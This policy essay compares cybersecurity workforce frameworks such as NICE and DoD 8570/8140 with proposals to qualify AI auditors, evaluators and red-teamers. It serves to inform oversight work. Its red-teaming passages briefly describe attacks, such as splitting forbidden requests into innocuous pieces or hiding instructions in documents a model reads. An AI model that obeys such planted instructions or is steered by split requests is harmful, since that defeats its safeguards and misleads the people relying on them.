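# Lessons from cybersecurity workforce frameworks for defining AI auditor and red-teamer roles

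## The cybersecurity frameworks and the AI jobs in question

AI auditors and AI red-teamers are outsiders who examine AI systems. An auditor judges whether a developer's claims about its system are true, and a red-teamer attacks the system to find out how it fails. Until recently, developers arranged these examinations as they chose, through private contracts. Governments have begun to ask for them, and anyone who asks has to decide who is qualified to do them. The cybersecurity field has faced the same question about its own specialists since the early 2000s. The US government produced the NICE Framework, a shared catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, and the Defense Department wrote rules, numbered 8570 and later 8140, that tied its cyber jobs to qualifications. Several bodies now want something similar for AI.

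### Why the question is urgent

Under an accord with the White House, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have until 31 December 2026 to each set up an in-house team and appoint an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and a committee of each board is to review how well the company has kept its promises. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses the date breaks no law. The terms that Reuters quoted set a date for hiring the auditor but no standard for the auditor's competence.

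Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit rule covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it has followed its own published safety framework. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" in the safety of such models, but nobody has yet said how a person would demonstrate it. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do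 It?* that no licence, certification or registry exists for the purpose. They run an AI assurance company and stand to gain from a new profession, but they describe the statute accurately on this point.

The accord and the Illinois law seem to use "auditor" for different work. The accord's auditors would monitor the safety of a model, which suggests repeated technical testing. The Illinois law calls for a yearly judgment on whether a company kept to its plan. Someone could be very good at one and poor at the other, which is a reason to describe the jobs before writing an examination for them.

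The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) announced a consortium that will help write a skills and competencies framework for AI assurance, its term for services that measure and vouch for the trustworthiness of AI systems. A certification or registration scheme for individuals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than the rest of the field. The roadmap says that setting up a regulated professional body straight away "may be premature". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiered certifications and endorsements for particular specialties.

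### Frameworks, certifications, licences and accreditation

These proposals draw on four different instruments, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A *competency framework* is a published description of what people in given roles must know and be able to do, but it does not qualify anyone for those roles. The cybersecurity example is the NICE Framework, which Petersen, Santos and colleagues call a "reference for describing and sharing information about cybersecurity work" in *Workforce Framework for Cybersecurity (NICE Framework)*. Employers and colleges can use it to write job advertisements and plan courses.

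A *certification* is a statement by a private or professional body that a person has met its standard, usually by passing an exam. Security+, from the trade association CompTIA, is a well-known example. No general law stops a person without it from working in security.

A *licence*, by contrast, is a legal requirement for doing the work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in *Data on certifications and licenses (CPS)*, likewise distinguishes a certification, which a non-governmental body issues, from a licence, which comes from a government agency. Singapore licenses penetration testers, who break into a client's computer systems by agreement to find weak points. The scheme opened in April 2022, and existing providers had until 11 October that year to apply if they wanted to keep selling the service, according to Wong and Lim's *CNP Update on licensable cybersecurity services (“LCS”)*.

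*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an organization is competent to test, audit or certify. The Defense Department, for instance, accepts a certificate only if its issuer's programme is accredited under ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. AI assurance lacks accreditation of this kind. The UK government found the quality of existing certificates in the field hard to establish, and none came from an organization accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service.

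In practice, the instruments overlap. In February 2026, Singapore's regulator announced that it would add mandatory certification requirements to its licence (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework*, 2026). A private certificate can also work much like a licence if a large enough employer requires it, which is roughly what happened at the Defense Department.

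### NICE, 8570 and 8140

The NICE Framework is named after the National Initiative for Cybersecurity Education, a programme at NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST's *NICE Framework History* traces it to 2007, when the Department of Homeland Security tried to set out the essential knowledge of a security practitioner. A council of federal chief information officers took up the task in 2008 and posted a first version in September 2012. Work roles, the named groups of tasks that now organize the framework, were added only in August 2017, with the first formal NIST publication. The job descriptions therefore took ten years, whereas Illinois has left about eighteen months between signing its law and the first audit year. The framework is voluntary for private employers, but a 2015 act of Congress required federal agencies to label their cyber positions with it. A revision in November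 2020 separated the main document from its lists of roles and statements so that NIST could update the lists more often, and the latest version in the NIST *Change Logs* is 2.2.0, dated 28 April 2026. The lists now include AI, but the planned additions described in NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce* cover protecting AI systems from attack, using AI in security work, and the consequences of AI for an organization's strategy and staffing, not judging a developer's safety claims.

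The Defense Department made certification compulsory through a directive in August 2004 and then a manual, the Department of Defense's *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005), known as 8570. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who protected its information systems had to hold an approved certificate that matched the category and level of their post. Technical staff needed at least the lowest-level certificate before they received privileged access, meaning the power to change a system's controls. The manual listed thirteen commercial certificates from five providers, and any one of four qualified someone for a mid-level technical post. In 2015 the department renumbered the parent directive as 8140, but the certificate manual remained in force until 15 February 2023, when the Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023)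 replaced it. Under the new manual, a certificate is one of several ways to meet the first half of the requirement, alongside education and training. For the second half, employees must show on the job that they can do the work, where applicable after a period under supervision, and nothing can substitute for this. *DoD 8570 Information Assurance (IA) Program Transition to DoD 8140 CWQP* (2024) describes the change as a move from a "compliance-based, prescriptive approach" to "the demonstration of capability", which suggests that officials no longer thought a certificate was enough.

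### Three AI jobs, one model

A hypothetical developer is about to release a model that can write and run software by itself. The developer has publicly claimed that the model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help, that its safeguards stop ordinary users from getting help with such an attack, and that the developer would have postponed the release if its tests had shown otherwise.

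An AI evaluator tests the claim about capability. She builds a set of practice networks, decides which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and checks that the solutions were not in its training data. She runs the test several times, then reports how many networks the model broke into (3 of 40, for example), along with the test conditions and the margin of error. She typically errs by underestimating the model, because she gives it worse tools or fewer attempts than an attacker would.

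AI red-teamers try to get past a model's safeguards. The term comes from the military, and the Defense Department's 2005 manual defined a red team as an "opposing force" that sets out to "expose and exploit" weaknesses on its own side. AI red-teamers look for failures, so they don't need a representative sample. They might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or hide an instruction in a document that the model will read. They then deliver a list of the attacks that worked, with the steps needed to repeat each one and an estimate of the harm it could do. One successful attack is enough to refute the claim that the safeguards hold, but a month without one proves much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded in a week.

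The AI auditor starts from a company's claims and other people's test results. The auditor checks whether the evaluator tested the version that the company released, and whether the company had fixed the weaknesses the red-teamer found by then or only recorded them. The auditor also checks who had the authority to postpone the release and whether the minutes show that this person saw the test results. This work requires documents and interviews as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues define it as "rigorous third-party verification" of safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. They would give auditors access to model internals, governance records and staff. The auditor produces a signed opinion based on stated criteria. An auditor's typical mistake is to accept tidy records as proof that the work they describe was done.

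In practice, these jobs overlap. One person may do two of them, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to evaluate systems as well as verify claims. Evaluators and red-teamers can also work for the developer, as many do in cybersecurity, but an auditor in the sense used here cannot be on the developer's staff. One person is also unlikely to have all the expertise an audit needs. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when a single organization lacks that expertise, which leaves open whether an individual, a team or a firm should hold the qualification.

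### What better oversight would mean

A credential for any of these jobs is worth having if it improves *oversight quality*, measured by how many of the real problems examiners find, how many false ones they report, and whether anyone acts on the findings.

Suppose that a trusted third party plants 20 faults in a test system and in the paperwork around it. The examiners report 15 problems, of which 12 are real. They have found 12 of 20, or 60 percent, and 3 of their 15 reports, or 20 percent, are false alarms. If the developer then repairs 9 of the 12, it has acted on 75 percent of the true findings. The share of all faults that the exercise removed is the product of the first and last figures:

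0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45

False alarms do not appear in that product, but they use up the developer's time and patience, and so tend to lower the second factor, the 75 percent. A better examination of candidates could raise the 60 percent and reduce false alarms, but it could do little directly about the 75 percent, which depends on whether the developer has a reason to listen.

Outside such an exercise, nobody knows the true number of faults, so an auditor who finds none may have examined a sound company or missed every fault. Planting faults is one way to address this. Others are to have two teams examine the same system independently, or to wait for accidents and check what earlier audits overlooked. A raw count of findings is no use because trivial complaints raise it as easily as good work does, and faults differ enormously in how much they matter.

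### Two predictions

People who favour a competency framework for AI oversight are relying, whether or not they spell it out, on something like this sequence:

1. Practitioners agree on what each job consists of, and the description stays accurate for long enough to be useful.
2. Somebody builds an assessment from the description, and people who pass it do the job better than people who fail.
3. Those who hire auditors and testers use the result, so the abler people get the work.
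4. With enough access and independence to use their skill, these people find more of the real problems and raise fewer false alarms.
5. Developers or regulators act on what they find.

The sceptical prediction is credentialism, the demand for certificates beyond what they show about ability to do the work. It has its own sequence:

1. A deadline creates demand for qualified people before anyone can measure the skill.
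2. Certifiers supply what they can examine quickly and cheaply, which is mostly knowledge of terms and published standards.
3. Regulators and customers, who cannot judge the skill themselves, make the certificate a condition of the work.
4. Candidates spend their time and money on the examination, while able people without the certificate go elsewhere.
5. Certified auditors check documents against a list, developers learn what is on the list, and the reports come back clean while the problems remain.

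Serious advocates of auditing also worry about the second sequence. Brundage and colleagues list keeping auditing from becoming a "checkbox exercise" first among their urgent challenges. The UK government's case for certification is more vulnerable to this problem. The government expects that firms could show customers they employ people with the right skills, that confidence in the market would rise, and that certified firms would win more business. All of that could happen under either prediction, because customers can gain confidence from a certificate that measures very little.

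The two sequences differ at the second link, in what the assessment measures, but they can both occur. An examination might keep out people who know nothing about AI while also excluding some of the best red-teamers, who saw no reason to take it. The first prediction is more demanding because every link must hold. Even an excellent examination achieves nothing if the auditors who pass it cannot see the model, or if the developer ignores their report and releases the model anyway. Growth in the number of certificate holders is equally consistent with both predictions, so it doesn't support either one over the other.

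## Judging whether the work is settled enough to standardize

The case for a competency framework depends first on whether the work is settled enough to describe. Cybersecurity specialists argued about this between 2010 and 2014. One expert committee advised the US government to wait until the work had settled, but an earlier report had argued that waiting was dangerous.

### The National Research Council's preconditions

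*Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (National Research Council, 2013) found that cybersecurity occupations needed specialized knowledge and advanced training but had "not yet sufficiently crystallized into specific professions". It used "professionalization" to cover exams, courses of study, apprenticeships, continuing education, licences and enforceable codes of ethics. It recommended such measures for an occupation only if two preconditions held and the benefits outweighed the costs.

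One precondition is that the work is well defined and stable. The National Research Council committee looked for a common body of knowledge, boundaries that separate the occupation from others, career ladders and agreed ethical standards. An occupation doesn't need all of these, but the more it has, the readier it is. Its knowledge can grow as long as a recognizable core stays the same. The other precondition is credible evidence of deficiencies among the people now doing the work, such as a lack of skills, legitimacy or accountability. The committee wanted advocates to identify each deficiency separately and argue compellingly that the specific measure they proposed would remedy it.

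An occupation that meets both preconditions can still be worse off after the change, and the committee described three trade-offs. First, a recognized profession attracts newcomers, but exams and fees keep others out, and people who moved into security from general IT may leave when they face new requirements. Second, a certificate helps employers who cannot judge applicants themselves, but it can give them false certainty. Employers who rely on it too heavily will screen out talented people, and some of the most effective cybersecurity workers were self-taught hackers. Third, a standard is valuable but does harm as it ages. The committee distinguished obsolescence, when the tested knowledge is out of date by the time everyone has agreed on the test, from ossification, when people stop learning because they have passed.

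The committee found only one compelling and widely accepted case for going ahead: digital forensics (the recovery of evidence from computers and phones) for use in court. Law and procedure define that work narrowly, it requires narrow expertise, and it was clear that examiners should be certified, then recertified periodically as accepted techniques change. Even so, two federal organizations described opposite policies to the National Research Council. One wanted all its examiners certified to make them more credible as witnesses. The other discouraged certification because a capable examiner might fail an exam and then have to answer for it in court.

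NIST later tested examiners of this kind. In *Results from a Black-Box Study for Digital Forensic Examiners*, Guttman, Laamanen and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers a copy of a hard drive from a mock case and 24 multiple-choice questions about it. The 102 people who finished averaged 18.5 correct answers. Those with a certificate from a professional association or agency averaged 19.05, about half a question more than the overall average. Guttman and colleagues warned that the sample was too small for meaningful conclusions, and 96 percent of the participants had completed some certification programme. Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, still concluded that certification was the only attribute associated with better scores. Given this weak evidence, the case for certifying forensic examiners rests mostly on how clearly the law defines their work, and much less on proof that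 certified examiners do it better.

### The case against waiting

*A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity* (2010) called for stronger credentials three years before the committee reported. Karen Evans, a former federal chief information officer, and Franklin Reeder wrote it for a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It quotes an estimate that the United States had about 1,000 people with the specialized skills to operate effectively in cyberspace and needed 10,000 to 30,000.

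Evans and Reeder's commission agreed that the existing certification regime created "a dangerously false sense of security", for two reasons. Individuals and employers were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably make anyone better at dealing with security risks, and the credentials rewarded expertise in documenting compliance over expertise in reducing risk. Evans also told SC Media that training did not necessarily match people's work. The commission proposed tougher certification that included a monitored practical test.

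Certifiers objected to a government-run board of examiners. Suzanne Kubota reported for Federal News Radio that (ISC)² had asked 700 security professionals whether such a board would close the gap between certificates and the skills that jobs required, and 69 percent said no. (ISC)² issues the widely held CISSP certificate, so it had an obvious interest in that answer.

In FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014), Reeder described his "surprise (and dismay)" at the committee's conclusion. He wrote that people could have made similar arguments about medicine in the first quarter of the twentieth century, and that waiting for cybersecurity to stabilize was "a dangerous notion". In the meantime, he thought, organizations at higher risk should insist on practical experience in the specific role.

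The medical comparison resolves little. The committee had used it too, noting that doctors were still debating how to train their successors a century after the 1910 Flexner report spurred reform of American medical education. It also asked whether cybersecurity would survive in anything like its present form for as long as medicine took to mature.

Both sides thought certificates could mislead employers, and they differed mainly on whether standardizing too early or too late would do more harm. Waiting makes sense if a bad standard is hard to withdraw and drives good people away. But if unqualified people are already selling their services to buyers who can't tell the difference, waiting lets them continue. Reeder's side is probably stronger for AI auditors than it was for cybersecurity, because Illinois has set a deadline and somebody will have to sign the audits whether or not the work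 has settled by 2028. That is a good reason to test candidates on practical work soon, but it doesn't make a fixed syllabus more accurate.

### How much AI auditors agree on

The evidence about AI auditing is thin, and most of it suggests that the field has not settled. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 that dealt with auditing how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. More than half of the 58 named no explicit auditor role. Some writers used "auditor" to mean an employee and others an outsider, but most often they did not indicate the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Fewer than 5 percent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues counted more than 28 auditing approaches and 33 qualities that audits were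 supposed to assess. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an approach without applying an existing one.

These figures describe one branch of auditing and come mostly from academic literature. The searches date from November 2024, well before Illinois passed its law. A new search might find more agreement.

Interviews suggest the work is slightly more settled. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, model evaluation, standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each is needed and how to apply them in practice. Groves and colleagues recommend splitting certification into modular tracks, since auditing AI in finance takes different knowledge from auditing it in social media.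 Research for the UK government with the Alan Turing Institute also found that governance audits depend more on leadership and strategy, while technical assessments need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

The National Research Council's committee thought it a mistake to impose one set of requirements on several distinct occupations, or to professionalize single roles, which it regarded as only the building blocks of a profession. By that standard, "AI assurance professional" is almost certainly too broad a category for a framework to describe. "AI auditor" may be about right, provided that people mean the same thing by it, but at the moment they don't. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats red-teaming as a form of auditing, and the people it calls auditors spent their sessions trying to make a shopping chatbot misbehave.

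### Testing work that AI tools now do

The committee worried in 2013 that threats and technologies were changing too fast. AI testing has the further problem that AI systems are learning to do the testing.

Park and colleagues had 71 people test a chatbot both with and without help from AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged likely failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, and individual testers tried a wider range of attacks. The suggestions also influenced what people tried next, sometimes narrowing it, and testers often accepted the agents' assessments and drafts with little change. The researchers then interviewed four practitioners whose job is to act on such findings, and who wanted to know what the audit had covered and whether they could repeat an attack after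 a fix. They also saw the agents as systems that somebody would have to evaluate and maintain.

A description of red-teaming written a few years ago might well have listed inventing attack prompts near the top. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the agents could supply many of the prompts, and people's remaining work was largely deciding whether to trust the agents' output. Someone trained for the older job might be poorly prepared for that work.

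AI models can also look for mistakes in the tests that evaluators use, with uneven results. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), several models searched for errors in BIXBench, a set of computational biology tasks. Gemini 3.0 Flash exactly identified 45.8 percent of the known errors from the task definitions alone, and 66.7 percent when it also had summaries of how AI agents had attempted the tasks. The same summaries made Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro less accurate. No model found one of the known errors, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", with or without the summaries. Automated audits of a model's behaviour have a related weakness, because what they elicit can depend on the context given to the auditing model (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026). Someone therefore has to choose that context and be able to defend the choice.

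Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* that automation should make human red-teamers more proficient and leave them in charge of judgments that depend on context. They compare red-teaming with content moderation, which platforms automated heavily even though it was unclear whether this made moderation more effective. The tools have improved a great deal since the paper was written, so its case for human judgment may need revising. Zhang, Suh and colleagues also observe that red-teaming lacks a standard measure of success, which is a harder problem. Without one, an examiner cannot set a pass mark, and a buyer cannot tell whether the AI tool or the human tester did better.

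### The three AI jobs against the preconditions

None of the three jobs has a proper career ladder. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, describes a field with "no clear career pathways", no agreed competency framework and no professional body. *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, quotes one practitioner who said that no university course existed and that all learning was "self-driven". The jobs differ on the committee's other criteria.

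| Criterion | AI evaluator | AI red-teamer | AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge and skills | Partly. Experimental design and statistics change slowly, while tools and test sets change quickly. | Weak. Thinking like an attacker is a lasting skill, but developers fix particular weaknesses and AI tools now suggest attacks. | Partly. Weighing evidence against criteria is an old skill, but the criteria for AI are new and few audits cite a standard. |
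| Clear role and boundaries | Partly. The product is a measurement, which is distinctive, but an evaluator may work for the developer or outside it. | Weak. Zhang and colleagues describe a workforce that runs from hired experts to unpaid volunteers. | Weak in the literature, where Davis and colleagues often found no explicit role. Illinois law is clearer, since a lead auditor must sign. |
| Career ladder | None recognized. People arrive from research and engineering. | None recognized, though security testing offers a nearby route. | None recognized, though internal audit and accountancy offer nearby routes. |
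| Agreed ethical standards | Partly. Scientific norms of honest reporting apply, but no common code covers dangerous results. | Weak. The work involves writing harmful requests, which a carelessly drafted code could forbid. | Partly. Independence and confidentiality are familiar duties, but the UK's code for AI assurance is still to come. |
| Credible evidence of deficiencies | Some. Published test sets contain errors that their makers missed. | Unclear. Without a measure of success, nobody can say how good current testers are. | Some. Employers report shortages, and many audits lack an independent auditor. |

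The evaluator role has the most settled knowledge, and the red-teamer role is the least ready to standardize. For auditors, readiness depends on the type of audit. A yearly check on whether a company followed its own published framework resembles digital forensics more than the rest of the field does, because a statute defines the question and someone is accountable for the result. But it still lacks an accepted procedure for answering that question.

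The row on deficiencies is weaker than it looks. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find people with the full range of skills, which is evidence of a shortage, not of bad work. By the committee's reasoning, a shortage is a reason to be wary of new barriers. The lack of independence is a real deficiency, and nearly three-quarters of the audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed were internal. But the researchers link this to who had access to the data and the model, and a certificate would not give outsiders that access. Under the committee's rule, an advocate of certification would have to show that testing auditors makes them better at finding problems, and would need a separate remedy for access.

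### Knowledge that lasts and knowledge that dates

The National Research Council's committee thought that core knowledge could remain stable even in a rapidly evolving profession. It advised certifiers to test fundamental concepts as far as possible, update their content quickly and recertify people periodically. For AI oversight, the core would probably include experimental design, statistics, evidence handling and ethics.

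The evaluator whose model broke into 3 of 40 practice networks observed a rate of 7.5 percent. If the 40 are a random sample of similar networks, Wilson's 1927 method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 20 percent. If the model had broken into none of them, the evaluator still could not have ruled out a true rate of 7 percent at that level of confidence. An evaluator who understands this can apply it to any model. She also needs to judge, without a formula, whether the 40 networks resemble the ones that real attackers would face.

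Evidence handling lasts for similar reasons. An examiner records the exact version of the system, the settings and every step so that somebody else can repeat the work. Guttman and colleagues' forensic test illustrates the contrast with product knowledge fairly well. All 102 participants correctly gave the drive image's hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered a file. Only 12 could say how many times a particular Samsung program had been "in focus", and the researchers suspected that analysis tools' differing terminology had confused people. On another question, most commercial tools wrongly reported a file as a Korean word-processor document, and 56 participants answered incorrectly. Checking the tool's output against the underlying data, a habit that Park and colleagues' testers tended to drop, would have helped there.

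Ethics belongs in the core as well, but someone who knows the work has to write the code of conduct. The committee noted that codes of conduct could clash with legitimate offensive operations in cybersecurity and could discourage employers from hiring reformed hackers. An AI red-teamer needs permission to write prompts asking a model for help with a crime, along with firm rules on who may see the answer and when to tell the developer.

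Other knowledge goes out of date within months or a few years: the wording that gets past a particular model's safeguards, the menus of a testing tool, the names of the leading test sets, the text of a new law. People need it to do the job, but it fits better in short courses and frequently revised annexes than in a certificate meant to last. NIST keeps NICE's lists separate from the main document for much the same reason.

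### Britain's decision to start with groundwork

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms they work for. It judged the market too immature for the last two. Process certification can be slow and expensive; under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average. It could also imply an agreement on methods that does not exist, and make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improves. There were too few standards to accredit firms against.

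The remaining option was to focus on individuals, which the government thought was the most promising route in the near term. But its objection about false consensus applies here too, because an exam also has to treat some method as correct. The government partly addressed this by putting a code of ethics and a description of skills before any certification or registration scheme. This resembles the National Research Council's suggestion that, while a field is short of people, it may be better to encourage professional measures than to require them.

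In June 2026, the government launched the consortium that is to do this work. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leads it for an initial period of one year. The other members include the national accreditation, standards and measurement bodies and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that co-published *Going pro?*. According to BCS, the consortium owes five things by the end of its first year:

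- a skills and competencies framework for AI assurance professionals;
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registration;
- requirements on the information that assurance providers need from clients;
- recommendations on data standards and on making the framework work internationally;
- recommendations on the future of the profession, including the choice between certification and registration.

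By early December 2026, about halfway through the year, it had apparently published none of them. That isn't late, but it means there is no British framework yet to copy or criticize. In September, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, described the field in terms close to the committee's list of missing characteristics. She said that people use the term "assurance" in slightly different ways, that "boundaries are not always neat" and that career routes are still developing (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

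BCS may not be the most neutral judge of whether the field is ready. It had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap appeared, and it already offers a certificate in the ethical building of AI. A consortium it leads is therefore unlikely to decide that the work is too unsettled for registration or certification. A more informative sign will be whether the skills framework treats evaluators, red-teamers and auditors as different jobs and identifies the parts its authors expect to replace.

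## Writing the job descriptions

A first framework for AI oversight could borrow its format from NICE. The text is free to copy, and Petersen and colleagues offer it as a guide for other fields describing their own work. The format works well for spelling out what a job consists of, but nobody has shown that it improves the work, partly because the US government has done little to find out.

### How NICE describes work

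NICE breaks work into short statements about tasks, knowledge and skills, which NIST calls TKS statements. A task statement describes a piece of work, such as "Troubleshoot system hardware and software." A knowledge statement describes what a person must understand to do a task. Petersen and colleagues define knowledge as "a retrievable set of concepts within memory" and give the example "Knowledge of cyberspace threats and vulnerabilities". A skill statement describes what the person must be able to do. They define skill as "the capacity to perform an observable action" and give the example "Skill in recognizing the alerts of an Intrusion Detection System" (software that warns of break-ins). A task may need several knowledge and skill statements, and the same statement can support many tasks, so NIST keeps one shared set of statements and builds the rest of the framework from it.

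NIST's *Task Knowledge Skill (TKS) Statements Authoring Guide for Workforce Frameworks* (2021) gives rules for writing these statements. A task statement starts with a verb, covers one activity and leaves out the purpose, since an employer may have several reasons for the same task. The guide rejects "Ensure that organizational privacy compliance obligations are identified" because "ensure" leaves it unclear who does the identifying. The better version begins with "Identify". A skill statement must describe something an observer could watch. "Skill in applying security controls" passes, but "Skill in structured analysis principles and methods" fails because it describes knowledge, which can't be observed directly.

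Applying these rules would reveal many of the faults in a first draft of an AI auditor's job description. For example, "Ensure that advanced models are safe" is an aim for a whole company and doesn't give an auditor a specific task.

A *work role* is a group of tasks that someone is responsible for. It need not be a whole job, and federal agencies can assign up to three roles to one position. In March 2025 the framework had 41 roles in five categories, according to NIST (2025).

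The NICE role closest to red-teaming is Vulnerability Analysis, which involves looking for weaknesses in systems and networks. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a reference list of the protection and defence roles, lists 96 statements for this role, compared with 205 for Defensive Cybersecurity and 74 for Infrastructure Support. In the 2017 edition, one of the role's tasks was to conduct authorized penetration tests, which drew on knowledge of testing principles and tools and skill in using them. Another was to write audit reports with technical and procedural findings and recommended fixes. Separate statements for testing and reporting help an employer notice when someone is good at breaking into systems but bad at writing reports.

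However, the statements don't specify how skilled a person must be. Someone who has run one supervised test and someone who has spent ten years testing banks' security could both claim skill in penetration testing.

*Competency areas* cover topics that cut across roles. NIST now defines one as a cluster of related knowledge and skill statements that correlates with the ability to perform tasks in a particular domain. In 2020, Petersen and colleagues used "competency" more loosely, for a way of assessing people. They described a competency called Data Analysis twice, in almost the same words. In one version, an employer gives the candidate a computer loaded with data and watches the analysis. In the other, a certification body sets a test, possibly on paper. People who passed either assessment could claim competency in data analysis, but they would have shown quite different things. An AI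 framework that names a competency without specifying how to assess it would create the same confusion.

### What NICE includes about AI

The NICE Framework covers AI mainly in a competency area called AI Security, which had only a title and a description until NIST added knowledge and skill statements in December 2025. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements, 31 of them new, and 20 skill statements, 7 of them new. NIST took the other 52 of the 90 from its existing cybersecurity statements.

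The competency area has 3.5 knowledge statements for every skill statement, whereas the whole framework had about 1.2. This emphasis on knowledge fits the area's purpose, since NIST had planned a "broad, basic set" of statements for people in many roles, but the set is much less useful for someone whose whole job is to test AI systems. A competency area also contains no tasks, so it does not define anyone's responsibilities.

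NIST also changed the description. The earlier wording, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, covered protecting AI from attack, containing it where it is used, and countering AI that has malicious intent or malicious users. The new one covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, in a way that maximizes benefits and minimizes risks. It no longer mentions containment or malicious AI, which are probably the parts closest to the oversight of advanced models, although individual statements may still deal with them.

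Version 2.2.0 of the NICE Framework, from April 2026, did not change AI Security. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) lists a new role for managing security risks that come through suppliers, with 35 new statements. It adds another 35 to two existing competency areas, cryptography and DevSecOps (building security into software development from the start). NIST's *Proposed NICE Framework Component Updates For Public Comment* (2025) had listed three new roles, but only the supplier role was added in this version. The framework now has 962 task statements, 693 knowledge statements and 556 skill statements.

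A set of statements that large needs constant upkeep. In these two updates NIST deleted "Skill in allocating resources", "Skill in developing technical reports" and "Knowledge of industry standards and best practices" as too broad. It also found two entries with the same text, "Knowledge of privacy laws and regulations". NIST had published its authoring rules more than four years earlier, so rules alone evidently don't prevent vague or duplicate entries. A first AI framework would do better with perhaps 50 statements that somebody has time to maintain.

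### What happened when federal agencies used the labels

NICE had its largest trial when a 2015 act required federal agencies to label their cyber positions. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, assigned each work role a three-digit code. Agencies had to give the right code to every position that involved IT or cybersecurity work, and "000" to every position that did not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, then checked the results.

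GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2019) compared the codes assigned to 120 randomly selected IT management positions at six agencies with the written descriptions of their duties. The code matched the description for 46 positions and didn't match for 63, and the agencies could not produce a description for the other 11. In the wider workforce data, 15,779 IT management positions, about 19 percent of the total, carried the code "000", which is for positions with no IT work. Most of these were probably errors, since officials expected very few IT managers to fit that code.

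The 63 mismatches overstate the problems with the role descriptions. In 51 of them the agency had used "000", and only 12 positions carried the code for a wrong role. When an agency chose a role and there was a description to check it against, the choice was right in 46 of 58 cases, or 79 percent. NASA and the General Services Administration accounted for 37 of the 63 mismatches. Both used "000" for positions where cybersecurity took up less than about a quarter of the work. Much of the trouble therefore came from uncertainty about which positions needed a role code at all.

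Some people misread the roles. The State Department labelled a programme manager as a cyber legal adviser. Treasury officials believed NICE had no role for managing cryptographic keys, but GAO found one that covered it. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency thought first-line supervisors, who made the final choice, had interpreted the roles differently.

Agencies later carried out all 28 of GAO's recommendations on coding, but coding problems remained. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) reports that the Department of Homeland Security had coded 688 IT management employees as "000", including IT project managers, even though NICE has a role for them. The Environmental Protection Agency gave a cyber code to anyone who spent at least 10 percent of their time on cyber work, while the State Department's threshold was 25 percent. Someone who spent 15 percent would therefore get a cyber code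 at the Environmental Protection Agency but not at the State Department. Seventeen of the 23 agencies had no defined threshold.

GAO also looked at how NIST runs the NICE programme, which had eight full-time staff and a budget of $4 million a year. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2023) reports that NIST had fully adopted one of nine recommended practices for measuring performance (involving stakeholders) and partly adopted five. The programme had counts of LinkedIn subscribers and conference attendance but no performance measures. Officials had left volunteers to write the measures, and the volunteers' skills and approaches varied too much for that to work. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) reports that NIST had carried out none of GAO's eight recommendations by March 2026. It also reports that OPM had built an online dashboard so that agencies could plan with their workforce data, but OPM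 was not using it, nor were five of the six agencies GAO asked.

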